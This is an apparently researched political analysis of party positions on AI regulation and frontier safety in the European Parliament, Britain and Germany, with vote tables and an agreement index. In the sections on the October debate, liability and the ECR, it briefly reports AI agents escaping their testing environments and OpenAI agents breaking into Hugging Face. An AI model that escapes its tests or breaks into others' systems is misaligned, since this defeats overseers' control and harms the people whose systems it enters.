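The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The hardest fight was over cameras that recognise people in public places. The EPP wanted to let the police use them in exceptional cases, such as a terrorist threat or a search for a missing person. Renew, the Socialists, the Greens and the Left opposed this, and all the EPP's amendments to allow it failed, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Some of the radical right agreed with the left. In The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*, Markus Buchheit of Germany's AfD compared the EPP's proposal to surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party.

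The same text required companies that make general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, and to register the models in an EU database before release. These provisions came closest to AI safety, and neither report mentions a dispute about them. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who steered the law through the Parliament with the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, said a very large majority of the EPP supported the whole text despite losing on the cameras.

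After negotiations with national governments, the Parliament approved the final law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that support went well beyond the centre. Seventy-seven per cent of those voting in Identity and Democracy, then the main radical right group, supported the law, as did 64 per cent in the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). The Left was the only group with a majority against it.

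The AfD abstained. Christine Anderson, one of its members, explained in *AI* (2024) that AI offered great opportunities but could lead to "social and digital hell" if criminals, companies or governments misused it. Her concern about governments fits the party's earlier opposition to compulsory Covid vaccination. That concern is a reason to distrust whoever enforces safety rules, but it has little to do with whether a frontier model needs a test before release.

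### What the AI Omnibus changed, and who wanted it

The Commission presented the AI Omnibus as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. The law delayed the rules for high-risk uses to give the industry time to put technical standards in place. It also banned tools that make nude images of people without their consent, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports that the law kept the AI Act's risk-based structure and core safeguards. The duties on frontier models did not change.

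Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish independent who sits with Renew, led the Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus. Committees approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament then adopted it as its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to *European Parliament adopts its position on AI Omnibus*, a notice from European Outdoor Group to makers of outdoor equipment.

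On 7 May the Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with national governments. Support then fell sharply, though the Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table compares that vote, as recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, with the vote on the AI Act. Each cell gives the number of members for, against and abstaining.

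| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | AI Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4 – 21 – 4 | 8 – 31 – 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58 – 6 – 0 | 35 – 2 – 9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129 – 0 – 1 | 114 – 4 – 11 |
| Renew Europe | 80 – 2 – 7 | 57 – 0 – 11 |
| European People's Party | 153 – 1 – 4 | 167 – 0 – 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38 – 8 – 13 | 13 – 0 – 62 |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots (2026) | 41 – 1 – 11 | 20 – 6 – 51 |
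| Europe of Sovereign Nations | (founded later) | 0 – 0 – 22 |
| Non-attached | 20 – 7 – 9 | 9 – 14 – 5 |
| **Total** | **523 – 46 – 49** | **423 – 57 – 174** |

The Left voted against both the AI Act and the new law that loosened it. The Greens did not want to loosen the Act either. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, both groups said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but welcomed the new law's ban on nude images. That may be why three-quarters of the Greens who voted supported the new law. Renew and the three groups to the right of the EPP complained that it did not simplify enough. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said his group would abstain for that reason.

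The Patriots went further and tabled a motion to reject the deal, which failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The motion was odd for a group that wanted lighter rules, because rejecting the deal would probably have let the high-risk rules apply from 2 August, the date negotiators were hurrying to beat. The Patriots had only 85 members, so at least 50 of the votes for the motion came from outside the group.

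National delegations mattered too. In March 2024, 65 of the 73 French members who voted supported the AI Act. In June 2026, 73 French members voted again, but only seven supported the Omnibus and 57 abstained. According to *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026), most French members of Renew and the Socialists abstained, so the French Patriots were not alone in withholding their support.

### Did the centre-right rely on groups to its right?

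The EPP did not need the three groups to its right to pass the Omnibus in the final vote. Those groups supplied 33 of the 423 votes in favour, while the EPP, Socialists, Renew and Greens supplied 373. If every member of the three groups to the right who supported the deal or abstained had voted against it, it would still have passed by 390 votes to 225.

Votes from the right helped more in March. The groups from the Left to the EPP and the non-attached members have about 525 seats in total, so at least 44 of the 569 votes for the Parliament's position must have come from further right. The EPP could have won without them that time too. But the Socialists knew throughout the negotiations that if they refused to compromise, the EPP could find a majority on its right, as it had on other laws. That may have made them more willing to accept delays than the final figures suggest.

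Parliament was more divided over a November 2025 resolution by Kokalari on AI in finance than over the Omnibus, adopting it by 426 votes to 182, with 39 abstentions. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence in financial sector* (2025) describes the resolution as a call to simplify the rules. The totals don't show whether the majority leaned left or right. Even a clear left–right split would reveal little about safety, because the resolution concerned fraud detection and financial advice.

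### The call to pace the frontier

Commission president von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in her annual State of the Union address to the Parliament on 16 September 2026. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her warning echoed an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

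The next day, Una Hajdari asked in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) whether the EU could act on such a pledge. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. The EU can restrict what they sell in Europe, but it cannot order a California lab to train its next model more slowly. Slowing development everywhere would require an agreement that includes the United States and China, and neither is an obvious member of a group of like-minded countries.

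On 22 October the Parliament debated global rules for AI in Strasbourg. No binding vote depended on the debate, so members could speak more freely than in June. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, listed the forums where the EU already discusses AI, from the G7 to the network of national AI safety institutes, and said the EU wanted joint work on evaluating models and verifying safety claims. Several members thought the EU should do more.

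The German Green Sergey Lagodinsky wanted his proposed arms-control treaty for AI to include the United States and China and to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code for developers in 2023. McNamara also argued for talking to China, because he said Europe has to negotiate with people it disagrees with, including at times its American allies. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, proposed a global forum that would bring the same powers together. All three wanted to involve more countries than von der Leyen had mentioned in September.

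The Greens shared the worry behind von der Leyen's speech but disliked its source. Alexandra Geese, also a German Green, said the technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", meaning Amodei's essay. According to Soares, she also cited former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had warned that financial incentives lead companies to avoid oversight. Geese thought legislators should set the slower pace, which she did not object to, because a company that calls for restraint can change its mind when a competitor releases a better model. Agius Saliba also rejected self-regulation.

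Axel Voss of the EPP proposed international inspections and compulsory tests, and wanted companies to report incidents and be liable for harm. His colleague Kokalari argued that Europe had to lead in developing AI if it wanted to shape the world's rules. Lagodinsky replied by pointing to AI agents that had escaped their testing environments and to the growing hacking skills of the newest models.

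### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The clearest clash on 22 October was over the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 but which was never adopted. It was meant to help people get compensation when AI harms them. A victim normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that its fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company's systems and the AI acted on its own. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

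The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported it but did not expect an agreement, because national governments had been very reluctant. He said the AI Act and a revised directive on defective products already covered part of the problem. Benifei has argued that they leave a gap, because a fine punishes a company without compensating anyone.

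Socialists and Greens want the Commission to propose AI liability rules again, while Kokalari says the AI Act is enough and parts of it have yet to take effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes this as a split within von der Leyen's majority, which includes the Socialists. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to a phone charger maker, which has to pay for the damage if its charger explodes. She called for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Donald Trump.

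Liability is partly a safety issue, because a developer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one even if no inspector is watching. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. But a general directive would mostly have helped people with ordinary complaints, such as a loan application rejected by a faulty program, so parties can fight over it for reasons that have little to do with cyberattacks. Liability also won't help much if the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

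Even if every Renew member joined them, the Socialists, Greens and Left would have only 311 seats, well short of a majority. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and governments would also have to agree to it, so for now the dispute is about a demand that the Parliament's left cannot carry through.

### The resolution of November 2026 and an index of agreement

The Parliament's latest vote on AI came on 12 November 2026, when it adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democracy by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution calls for human oversight of AI in EU institutions, preference for European tools, a reform of European electoral law, new rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and an "AI observatory" within the Parliament. It also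 asks the EU to lead the way to an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications.

Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP, drafted the report behind the resolution, according to the European Parliament's *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026) ("draft report on the institutional aspects of artificial intelligence"). The resolution is not binding. The vote totals don't show whether members who voted against it objected to the electoral reform, the new rights or the treaty.

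Political scientists usually measure how united members were in a vote with an index devised by Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland:

agreement = (*M* − ½ × (*T* − *M*)) / *T*

Here *T* is the total number of members who voted for, voted against or abstained, and *M* is the largest of those three groups. In the November vote, *T* is 598 and *M* is the 405 members who supported the resolution, so 193 voted against it or abstained. Subtracting half of 193 from 405 gives 308.5, and dividing that by 598 gives about 0.52.

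The index is 1 if all members make the same choice and 0 if they split equally between yes, no and abstention. An even split between yes and no, with no abstentions, gives 0.25. The index treats abstention as a third position, as distinct as a yes or a no, so Parliament's score on the Omnibus would have been the same if 174 members had voted against and 57 had abstained.

The Brussels Times gave no breakdown by group for November, but HowTheyVote.eu has one for four other AI votes, including those on the AI Act and the Omnibus. HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the Parliament's approval of an international treaty in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Its *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* records the passage of a non-binding resolution on AI and trade in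 May 2026, by 527 to 62, with 59 abstentions. The table shows the index for each of the four votes. The average weights the groups by how many of their members voted and leaves out the non-attached.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | AI treaty, March 2026 | AI and trade, May 2026 | AI Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
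| Socialists and Democrats | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Renew Europe | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| European People's Party | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots (2026) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | (founded later) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| **Average of the groups** | **0.84** | **0.95** | **0.86** | **0.79** |
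| **Whole House** | **0.77** | **0.58** | **0.72** | **0.47** |

When an issue is partisan, members of the same group vote alike while the House as a whole divides, so average agreement within the groups is much higher than agreement across the House. The two figures were close on the AI Act because most groups supported it. They were more than a third of a point apart on the treaty. The gap was nearly as wide on the Omnibus, but most of the right abstained, which is a milder disagreement than voting no.

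The November figure for the whole House, 0.52, is between those for the treaty and the Omnibus. Without the breakdown by group, it could mean either that Parliament was divided between groups or that several groups were divided internally.

### Do parties agree abroad and divide at home?

One reading of the autumn is that European parties agree on international measures for AI and disagree only about binding rules at home. The October debate fits this reading well, since Soares reported broad support for cooperation with the United States and China, while members argued over liability and the burden on European companies.

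The votes fit it badly, because the treaty, an international measure, divided the Parliament more sharply by group than the Omnibus, a domestic one. Of the 439 members from the Left to the EPP who voted on the treaty, 438 supported it and one abstained. Among the Patriots, 56 voted against it and seven abstained. All 25 members of Europe of Sovereign Nations who took part opposed it, and most of the ECR abstained. Members to the right of the EPP cast 92 of the 101 votes against the treaty, but only six of the 57 against the Omnibus.

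The treaty is also imperfect evidence. It comes from the Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, and it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A nationalist could vote against it out of dislike for international human rights bodies without having any view on AI. The vote would then reflect the divide between European integration and national sovereignty. A treaty to restrain frontier models would probably meet some of the same hostility. It would also have to give outsiders a right to inspect, which would intrude on national sovereignty more than anything in the Council of Europe's text.

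In November, 193 members did not support the call for an agreement modelled on non-proliferation. In March, 162 of the 175 members who did not support the treaty came from the three groups to the EPP's right, so most of the 193 probably came from those groups too.

The other groups may also agree less than they appear to. It is easy to support a treaty that nobody has drafted. Voss's proposals show that a written treaty would require Europe to pass laws on inspections, compulsory tests and liability. The AI Act does not require a public inspector's approval before release. Once a treaty was drafted, an EPP member who agrees with Kokalari that Europe has enough rules would have to decide whether to oppose the treaty on the same grounds.

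### The groups to the right of the EPP

Soares's account of the October debate quotes nobody from the ECR, the Patriots or Europe of Sovereign Nations, so their views on slowing frontier AI have to be inferred from earlier votes. On economic questions they resemble the radical right in national parliaments, which talks about AI much as conservatives do, according to Chueri and Törnberg. In May 2026, 68 of the 76 ECR members and 51 of the 77 Patriots who took part supported the trade resolution, which presents AI as a way to speed up exports and cut customs delays. Europe of Sovereign Nations opposed the resolution almost as solidly as it had opposed the treaty.

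All three groups thought the Omnibus did too little to simplify the AI Act, but only some of the ECR's demands bear on safety. One ECR amendment would have tied the "high-risk" label to a genuine safety function, which would probably have taken some software out of the strictest rules. Another would have specified that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, according to Pisonero Hernàndez in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The Act already exempts most such work, so this amendment was probably meant to strengthen the exemption.

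The ECR's position would leave testing and development to the companies, whereas the liability act from the Greens' van Sparrentak would make them pay for what goes wrong at those stages. The difference matters more for frontier models than for most products, because some of the worst incidents so far have involved agents that escaped from a test. A law that applied only after a model's release would not cover an agent that broke into another company's systems months earlier.

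The Parliament never voted on the ECR's amendments because they fell automatically when the compromise passed. The first recorded vote that puts party groups on opposite sides of a frontier safety question could easily be on a similarly technical matter.

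## Britain: a cross-party campaign and a government warning

Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed and has no comparable law, so British politicians had no such rules to loosen in 2026. Instead, they argued about whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities and might escape human control. That question concerns AI safety more directly than anything the European Parliament has voted on.

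### Recruiting legislators one at a time

Most of the pressure came through ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. It asked legislators to sign a statement that Britain could enjoy AI's benefits by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 had signed, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Because the promise was in Labour's 2024 manifesto, Labour members could sign without rebelling, and Conservatives could sign to point out that the government had not kept it.

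Two former ministers, Des Browne from Labour and Zac Goldsmith from the Conservatives, helped lead the campaign. They urged Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against strict rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 32 of them from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

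ControlAI also helped legislators with their next steps. In January a Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax, told the House of Lords that there might be only five years to protect humanity from superintelligence (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support. The group then worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

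Recruiting supporters from every party makes it harder for any one party to attack the cause, because some of its own members have signed. But signing doesn't commit a signatory's party. Peers have more freedom than most politicians because they hold their seats for life and never face voters.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes to propose legislation, to introduce a bill banning the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill. Ten Minute Rule bills seldom become law without government support, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

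ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft text, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. It means an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody has built such a system, so most of the draft deals with the steps that might lead to one:

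- Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and report suspicious customers.
- Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to stop models from getting materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology.
- Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without a person approving each important stage, would be a crime.

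Anyone who deliberately or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would order the model destroyed.

The draft is much stricter than its title suggests. It presumes a substantial risk whenever a developer's work makes a model materially better at one of the listed skills. Hacking is one of them, and new frontier models are usually better at it. A court would then have to decide whether the developer had taken proper care. The ban on automated research could also cover work that leading companies already do. A legislator who wants to prevent superintelligence could still think the draft goes too far.

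On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

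Stan lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians among the signatories but doesn't say how many came from each party. The letter is good evidence that support crosses party lines, but the 70 who signed are only about one in 20 members of the two houses, so it is weak evidence that any party as a whole agrees. Fewer Westminster politicians signed it than signed ControlAI's milder statement, possibly because a ban is a bolder demand or because they had less time.

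Sobel's bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November. Six days later, Ben Lake of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs had apparently not debated Sobel's bill by then.

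### Why the government refused

The government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no point in passing a bill "for the sake of doing a bill".

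John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Narayan's argument also covers only training in Britain, so it would not apply to a company that trained a model in California and ran it in Manchester. ControlAI's draft would ban operating a superintelligent system as well as building one.

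Copyright is a strange basis for safety policy because the supposed ban could disappear without anyone deciding that superintelligence was safe. Ministers could change the law to attract AI companies, or licensing deals could make lawful training cheaper.

Other members wanted legislation for different reasons. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) reported on 14 September that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for a comprehensive AI law with a new oversight system, a demand that was mainly about AI regulation in general.

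### Burnham's warning

At the start of 2026 ministers mostly left AI to existing sector regulators. In February Lord Leong, speaking for the government, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In July ministers were preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Burnham became prime minister that month, and in September he promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency.

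On 27 November, the government still presented safety partly as a way to promote AI. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, wrote that Britain wanted international action on critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth" (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Three days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister on behalf of the Commons' other committees. He read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute believed, though it remained highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes another passage from the letter, in which the institute warns that there might be no clear evidence of a sharp acceleration until it was under way.

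Burnham's more immediate concern was a cyberattack that had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the attackers had used AI tools. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. It would rest on four principles:

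- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

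None of this would require a developer to do anything under British law. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. The AI Act already requires the largest providers to test their models and report serious incidents, so EU law is ahead of what Burnham hopes to negotiate. His government's position on the danger had changed a great deal since January, much more than its position on domestic legislation for frontier models.

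### Where the parties stand

Labour's main disagreement is between ministers and backbenchers. Sobel wants a ban, and Dawn Butler, who chairs Labour's London MPs, called for new AI legislation in *Dawn Butler MP* (2026). On the morning of Burnham's hearing, Liz Kendall complained in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that the government had not made AI a top priority, but her main concern was that Britain should benefit economically.

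Some Conservatives support a ban, while others want a light general law. In June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes asked for a bill based on broad principles that would cover every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It would apply to recruitment software as well as frontier models. The party preferred a light touch in its 2024 manifesto, according to the Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*.

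Liberal Democrat politicians are also among the signatories. In November their MP Victoria Collins asked whether the G20 presidency would cover attacks on AI models, attacks that use AI, and the protection of infrastructure. Her question prompted Elmore's answer about adoption and growth.

Plaid Cymru has moved furthest. It made no pledge on AI in 2024, but Lake called for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Some SNP politicians signed the letter, but this does not commit the party to a ban. The Greens wanted careful regulation in 2024. Reform UK, on the radical right, did not mention AI in its manifesto that year, and its position on frontier models is the hardest to predict.

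| Party | Frontier risk and binding rules | Other questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour government | Seeks an international compact; rejects Sobel's bill | Growth, cyber defence, copyright |
| Labour backbenchers | Some want a ban, others a broader law | Jobs, rights, ties to American firms |
| Conservatives | Some signed the letter; no sign of a united position | Light touch and protection for creative industries (2024) |
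| Liberal Democrats | Some signed the letter; Collins pressed ministers on security | Growth with guardrails (2024) |
| Plaid Cymru | Lake wants binding rules | No pledge (2024) |
| SNP | Some signed the letter | Open and ethical use in the public sector (2024) |
| Greens | Careful regulation (2024) | Effects on working life (2024) |
| Reform UK | Unclear | No mention of AI (2024) |

Voters divide by party on jobs, as in the 20-point gap over a tax on AI work. Disputes over data centres and copyright also set economic growth against local or professional interests, but people on both sides could support tests for dangerous models.

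Relations with American companies could cause a sharper dispute. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers why Matt Clifford could remain chair of a government research agency while taking a senior job at Anthropic. Burnham consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before his warning. Critics could claim that the companies had asked for his policy, as the Green politician Alexandra Geese did about von der Leyen's speech.

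Relations with the EU could also divide British parties on AI. In 2024 the Liberal Democrats, Greens and SNP wanted to rejoin the EU's single market, which would bring Britain under the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*. A party that accepted strict British rules might oppose the same rules if the EU made them.

### Can the issue stay cross-party?

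The best evidence that it can is in Burnham's testimony. He credited Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, with founding the AI Security Institute, and called it a global asset. If the Conservatives attacked the institute's warnings, they would therefore be attacking their own creation. Burnham's principles are also so general that an opposition party could accept them without giving up much.

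But the prime minister has now tied his name, his presidency and his home region to AI safety. Austria's People's Party opposed the Zwentendorf nuclear plant partly to hurt the chancellor. British opposition parties may be tempted to do the same with AI safety if the Manchester summit fails, or if Burnham turns the compact into a law that imposes costs on business. The next general election is due by August 2029.

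Donald Trump is another source of pressure. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A British party that wanted to stay close to him would have a reason to reject Burnham's compact, and Reform UK is the most likely candidate because many of its politicians admire Trump.

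Commentators already expect a party fight. In October Freedman (2026) published a guest post by the polling firm Focaldata titled *AI as the next political divide*, and on 4 December PoliticsHome (2026) published an article on where the dividing lines were being drawn. Such pieces can encourage parties to choose sides, but they are poor evidence that parties have done so.

Cross-party lobbying can do little about these pressures. It gave Conservatives a way to support safety rules before Burnham made them his cause, and some will probably keep supporting them. But their leaders can overrule them on an important vote, and the campaign depends heavily on one organisation, ControlAI, which drafted the bill, published the letter and advised on debates. Opponents could attack ControlAI or its wealthy donors instead of answering its arguments.

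For now, AI safety in Britain fails the distance test. The government rejects the one bill that would ban superintelligence, but members of several parties, including its own, support the bill. The conflict is mostly between ministers and backbenchers, and no large party has campaigned against binding rules for frontier models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel tried to amend, may be the first chance to see whether rival party leaders would tell their members to vote on opposite sides.

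## Germany and Romania: two national debates on AI

In Britain the campaign for AI safety rules drew signatures from almost every party. In Germany the Greens have adopted AI safety as their issue, while the radical-right AfD wants the country to build and use far more AI. In Romania the nationalists are the critics, and they object to AI itself.

### The German law on enforcing the AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country, but each government had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce most of it. Germany's bill, paper 21/4594, had its first debate in the Bundestag on 20 March 2026. The bill made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecoms networks, the main supervisor of AI, and it set up a test environment where start-ups can try out applications before selling them.

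German authorities will enforce the Act's bans, its rules for high-risk uses and its transparency duties, while the Commission supervises the makers of frontier models. A party's vote on this bill is therefore evidence of its views on AI regulation in general, but very little evidence of its views on AI safety.

The digital affairs committee finished its work on 10 June. Its report on the bill, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), gives each group's vote and reasons. The same day, the committee reported on two opposition motions, one from the Left on the social risks of AI and a 2025 motion from the Greens on implementing the AI Act faster. The table shows the groups' votes in committee.

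| Proposal | Christian Democrats | SPD | AfD | Greens | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill implementing the AI Act | For | For | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Coalition's amendments to the bill | For | For | Against | Abstained | For |
| Coalition's resolution on the regulator's advice to firms | For | For | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Greens' 21 further demands | Against | Against | Against | For | For |
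| Left's motion on social risks | Against | Against | Against | For | For |
| Greens' motion of 2025 | Against | Against | Against | For | Abstained |

The AfD and the Greens both voted against the bill, for opposite reasons. The AfD called it a bureaucratic monstrosity that would cost an extra €49 million a year, create 43 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and divide responsibility among six federal authorities and 16 state ones. The Greens thought supervision would be too weak, with too few staff and no truly independent oversight. The Left also worried about independence, because the regulator's leadership would run the chamber that handles the most sensitive cases. But it welcomed having supervisors at all and abstained.

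None of these positions was very firm. Five other committees gave an opinion on the bill that day. In the labour committee the Left voted against it, and in the culture committee the Greens abstained.

The Greens' 21 demands included a public register of the AI that federal offices use, an independent advisory board, and an end to biometric identification in public places, whether live or from recordings. They also wanted to ban training AI on personal data that the state had collected under its official powers. Their demand closest to AI safety was that officials search incoming complaints for early signs of systemic risk. Nobody in the committee proposed anything on loss of control.

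The Left's motion was about biased software, job cuts, surveillance at work and electricity use. It also asked the government to resist any loosening of the AI Act in Brussels. The AfD said the motion would hold back competition, innovation and efficiency. The SPD raised little objection to its content, saying that the government's bill already met its central aims and that events in Brussels had overtaken the motion.

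That answer is a reason not to read too much into the table. German coalition partners normally agree to vote together and to reject opposition motions, whatever their members think of them. In the three rows where the SPD and the AfD both voted no, the SPD was mainly keeping its agreement with the Christian Democrats, so the shared votes don't show a bloc against stricter rules. The AfD had no such agreement, so its votes are better evidence of what it wants.

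The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) records that the full house passed the committee's version of the bill on 11 June. The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July, five days before the Commission gained its powers over frontier models.

### The AfD's plan for a national AI push

On 12 June, the day after that vote, the Bundestag debated two AfD motions. The AfD-Fraktion's *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* ("bring Germany into the AI future", 2026, paper 21/6354) is the fullest statement of the party's position. The AfD argues that Germany is at risk of becoming a "digital colony" that buys its AI from abroad and gives up control of its data. The party mocks the government's AI strategy for worrying about supposedly discriminatory algorithms while setting no ambitious goals.

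Most of the ten demands could have come from a business lobby with unusual views on energy:

- Germany should restart its nuclear power stations as fast as possible, keep burning coal and work for an end to sanctions on Russia.
- The government should plan energy supply and data centres together.
- The EU should scrap at least 80 per cent of its bureaucracy, or make way for a new organisation that guarantees Germany access to the single market.
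- Insurers and pension funds should put more money into German start-ups.
- The armed forces and federal police should buy more of their AI from German firms.

The AfD complained of a "rampant" package of EU bureaucracy on AI. It did not name the AI Act as a target, but the 80 per cent cut it demanded would be hard to make without touching the Act. Two other demands are closer to safety: ethical rules, without exceptions, that always leave the final decision to a human, and stronger IT infrastructure with AI-based defences against attack. Either could support an argument for testing frontier models before release, though the AfD did not make that argument.

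The second motion, the AfD parliamentary group's *Technologische Souveränität durch deutsches Fachwissen sichern*, proposed a joint European AI project modelled on Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European states built up together. This can fit with the party's hostility to Brussels, because governments can run such a project between themselves without the Commission.

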